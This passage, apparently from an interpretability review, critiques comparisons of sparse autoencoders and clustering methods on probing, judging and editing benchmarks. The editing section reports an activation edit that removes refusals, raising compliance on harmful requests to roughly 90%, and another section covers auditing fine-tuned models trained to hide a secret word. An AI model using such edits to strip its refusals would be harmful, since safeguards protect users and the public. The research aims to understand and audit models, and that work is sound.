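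Ties may also have lowered the SAE's AUROC. If a feature activates on 80% of the texts with a concept and on none of the others, it never ranks a text without the concept above one with it. But the remaining 20% of the texts with the concept tie at zero with all the texts without it, so the AUROC is 0.9. Cosine similarities almost never tie, so scoring texts by their cosine similarity to the SAE's directions would make the comparison fairer.

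The concepts come from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features, which should favour SAEs. But the feature each concept came from scored only 0.755 on average, well below the best feature in the same dictionary. Either many of the descriptions are wrong, or the features respond to only part of what their descriptions cover. These results come from one layer of one small model, so the ranking could easily change in other layers or models.

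### Predicting labels from a few regions or features

Rumbelow's classifiers, trained on the share of a text's tokens in each region, come from SAEBench, another collection of tests. With 20,295 regions, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 96% for classifiers trained on the full activations, which gives the ratio of 90.5%. If guessing gets half the answers right, the regions preserve about 80% of the improvement over guessing. The dictionary of 203 regions preserves about 62%, which is quite good for a code that records only which region each token falls in.

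Random directions would also divide the space into regions, and a classifier could learn from how many tokens fell in each. Repeating the test with 20,295 random directions would show how much the result depends on the method's choice of exemplars.

SAEBench also measures how well a single region or feature predicts a label, which is a closer test of whether it is a concept. The best single region in the 203-region dictionary was 64% accurate, compared with 65% for the best single unit of the residual stream. A finer dictionary reached 66%. Clustering thus has almost no advantage over the units it started from, at least when the test uses only which region each token falls in. Its better result on AxBench used the regions' means as directions.

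Ghosh and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on the same layer of the same model, and its best single features averaged 80.5%. This doesn't yet show that SAEs are better, because those features were chosen from 16,384, and about 1,290 features were active on an average token, which is hardly sparse. A comparison with equal dictionary sizes and equally compact codes would be more informative.

### Finding a hidden word

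A different kind of prediction test uses a network with a known secret. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each with a secret word such as "gold". Each version gives hints about its word but avoids saying it. Rumbelow tested whether Exemplar Partitioning could find the words:

1. Collect 500 conversations with a fine-tuned model.
2. Record its activations at the two formatting tokens that open each of its turns, where the secret word never appears.
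3. Record the original model's activations for the same conversations at the same places.
4. Build the regions, and keep those that contain activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original.
5. Rank the vocabulary by the similarity of each token's embedding to the region's mean.

In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four highest-ranked tokens for at least one of these new regions, and in 12 it ranked first. For "book" and "song", the regions gave related words such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the total to 19 models. Rumbelow found nothing for "rock" or "salt".

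This is some of the best evidence that regions can belong to a network, because it includes a comparison with the original model. Both models read the same text, so the text alone can't explain a region that only the fine-tuned model produces. Chance can't explain it either. Gemma's vocabulary has around 256,000 tokens, so the probability that a particular word would reach the top four in any of a hundred random rankings is well under 1%.

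The method is less impressive as a way to uncover secrets. Anyone who reads 500 conversations full of hints about gold could probably guess the word. An auditor would also have to recognise the right word among the top tokens of several regions without knowing the answer. It would be useful to compare the method with a simpler one, such as subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and ranking the vocabulary by the result.

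### Asking a judge to spot the real group

A test of the k-means tree measured whether the examples in a cluster belong together. In each of 500 trials, a language model compared two sets of 20 text snippets, each snippet with one token highlighted. The real set contained the top 20 examples from one cluster, and the decoy set contained one example from each of 20 other clusters. The model picked the real set about 97% of the time. In the same test on an SAE with 65,536 features, it was right about 79% of the time. Assuming the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell the sets apart, it could tell them apart in about 94% of the trials for clusters and 58% for SAE features.

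Clustering's apparent advantage is hard to interpret because its examples were selected much more strictly than the SAE's. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidate examples, so the top 20 were the best 0.01%. An SAE feature had about 39 candidates on average, so its top 20 included roughly half of everything that activated it. The author acknowledges this and suggests that weak activations may have confused the judge.

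Drawing 39 members of each cluster at random and keeping the 20 closest to the centre would be an easy way to remove most of the difference. The judge would then see about half of the available examples from each method. Giving SAE features as many candidates as clusters have would require far more text. For a feature that activates on one token in a thousand, collecting 161,000 examples takes 161 million tokens.

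A fair comparison would also use the same text, a similar number of groups and features, and equally difficult decoys. Decoys from 20 unrelated clusters are easy to recognise. Taking them from neighbouring clusters would test whether the boundaries between clusters are meaningful. This matters for the finer levels of the tree, where some splits put the same verbs on both sides.

Repeated words are another problem. If all 20 highlighted tokens in one set are "in", the judge can answer from that word alone. Clusters from an untrained network would therefore probably do very well. Requiring 20 different words in each set would rule out this shortcut, but it would also exclude clusters that distinguish different uses of a single word.

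### Changing what the network does

Coherent examples don't show that the network uses a cluster. One test of the tree's clusters replaced a single activation in Qwen2.5 with a cluster's centre, scaled to be as far from the overall mean as the original activation. After "import java", the model would normally continue with a Java library. With the centre of a cluster for "org" in place of the activation, it continued with a name beginning "org". In the other example, the replacement was made in the middle of a sentence, using the centre of a cluster for full stops. The model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

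The author shows only these two cases, and neither is surprising. The cluster's centre is an average of activations for "org", so the model processes it like "org". Inserting a single activation from an ordinary "org" token would probably have had the same effect, without any clustering. A stronger test would insert the centres of two neighbouring clusters, such as those for "in" after a verb and "in" in medical text, and check whether the continuations differ as the labels predict.

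Rumbelow's editing experiment has better controls. It uses the regions that contain only harmful or only benign prompts. At one layer, the edit removes the part of an activation that lies along the harmful regions' means, and replaces it with the corresponding part of the average benign region:

x′ = x − P(x − μ) + P(b − μ)

Here μ is the centre from calibration, b is the average of the benign regions' means, and P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the harmful regions' means, measured from μ. Intervening at layer 14 raised compliance on 32 harmful requests from 0% to 88% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and to 91% in Llama-3.1-8B, which also started at 0%. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Removing the harmful part without adding the benign part resulted in 0% compliance in Gemma and 34% in Llama.

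The tests with random directions show that a large edit alone isn't enough to break the models' refusals. But the edit worked poorly at the other layers Rumbelow tried, including those where the harmful and benign regions were most clearly separated. At those layers, compliance was only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama. We therefore can't infer where a network uses a division between groups from how clearly the groups are separated.

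It is also unclear how much the regions contribute. Rumbelow used labels to choose them, and Arditi and colleagues had already reported that a single direction controls refusal. If a direction computed from the same labelled prompts worked equally well, the regions would be unnecessary.

Finer edits are harder. SAEBench includes RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, while preserving the others. The 203-region dictionary scored 0.05 for changing the target and 0.53 for preserving the rest. Its average of 0.29 is below the 0.5 or so that an edit that did nothing should score for preserving everything. This dictionary is very coarse and rebuilds each activation from a single direction, so a finer one might do better. Shafran and colleagues made successful edits with region centres on similar questions, which suggests that clustering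 itself doesn't prevent such edits.

SAEs do much better on RAVEL, the benchmark used for the causal-editing scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but so do the baselines with random parts. Future comparisons should edit the same layer on the same prompts, make edits of equal size, and rerun every method with random directions in place of the learned ones.
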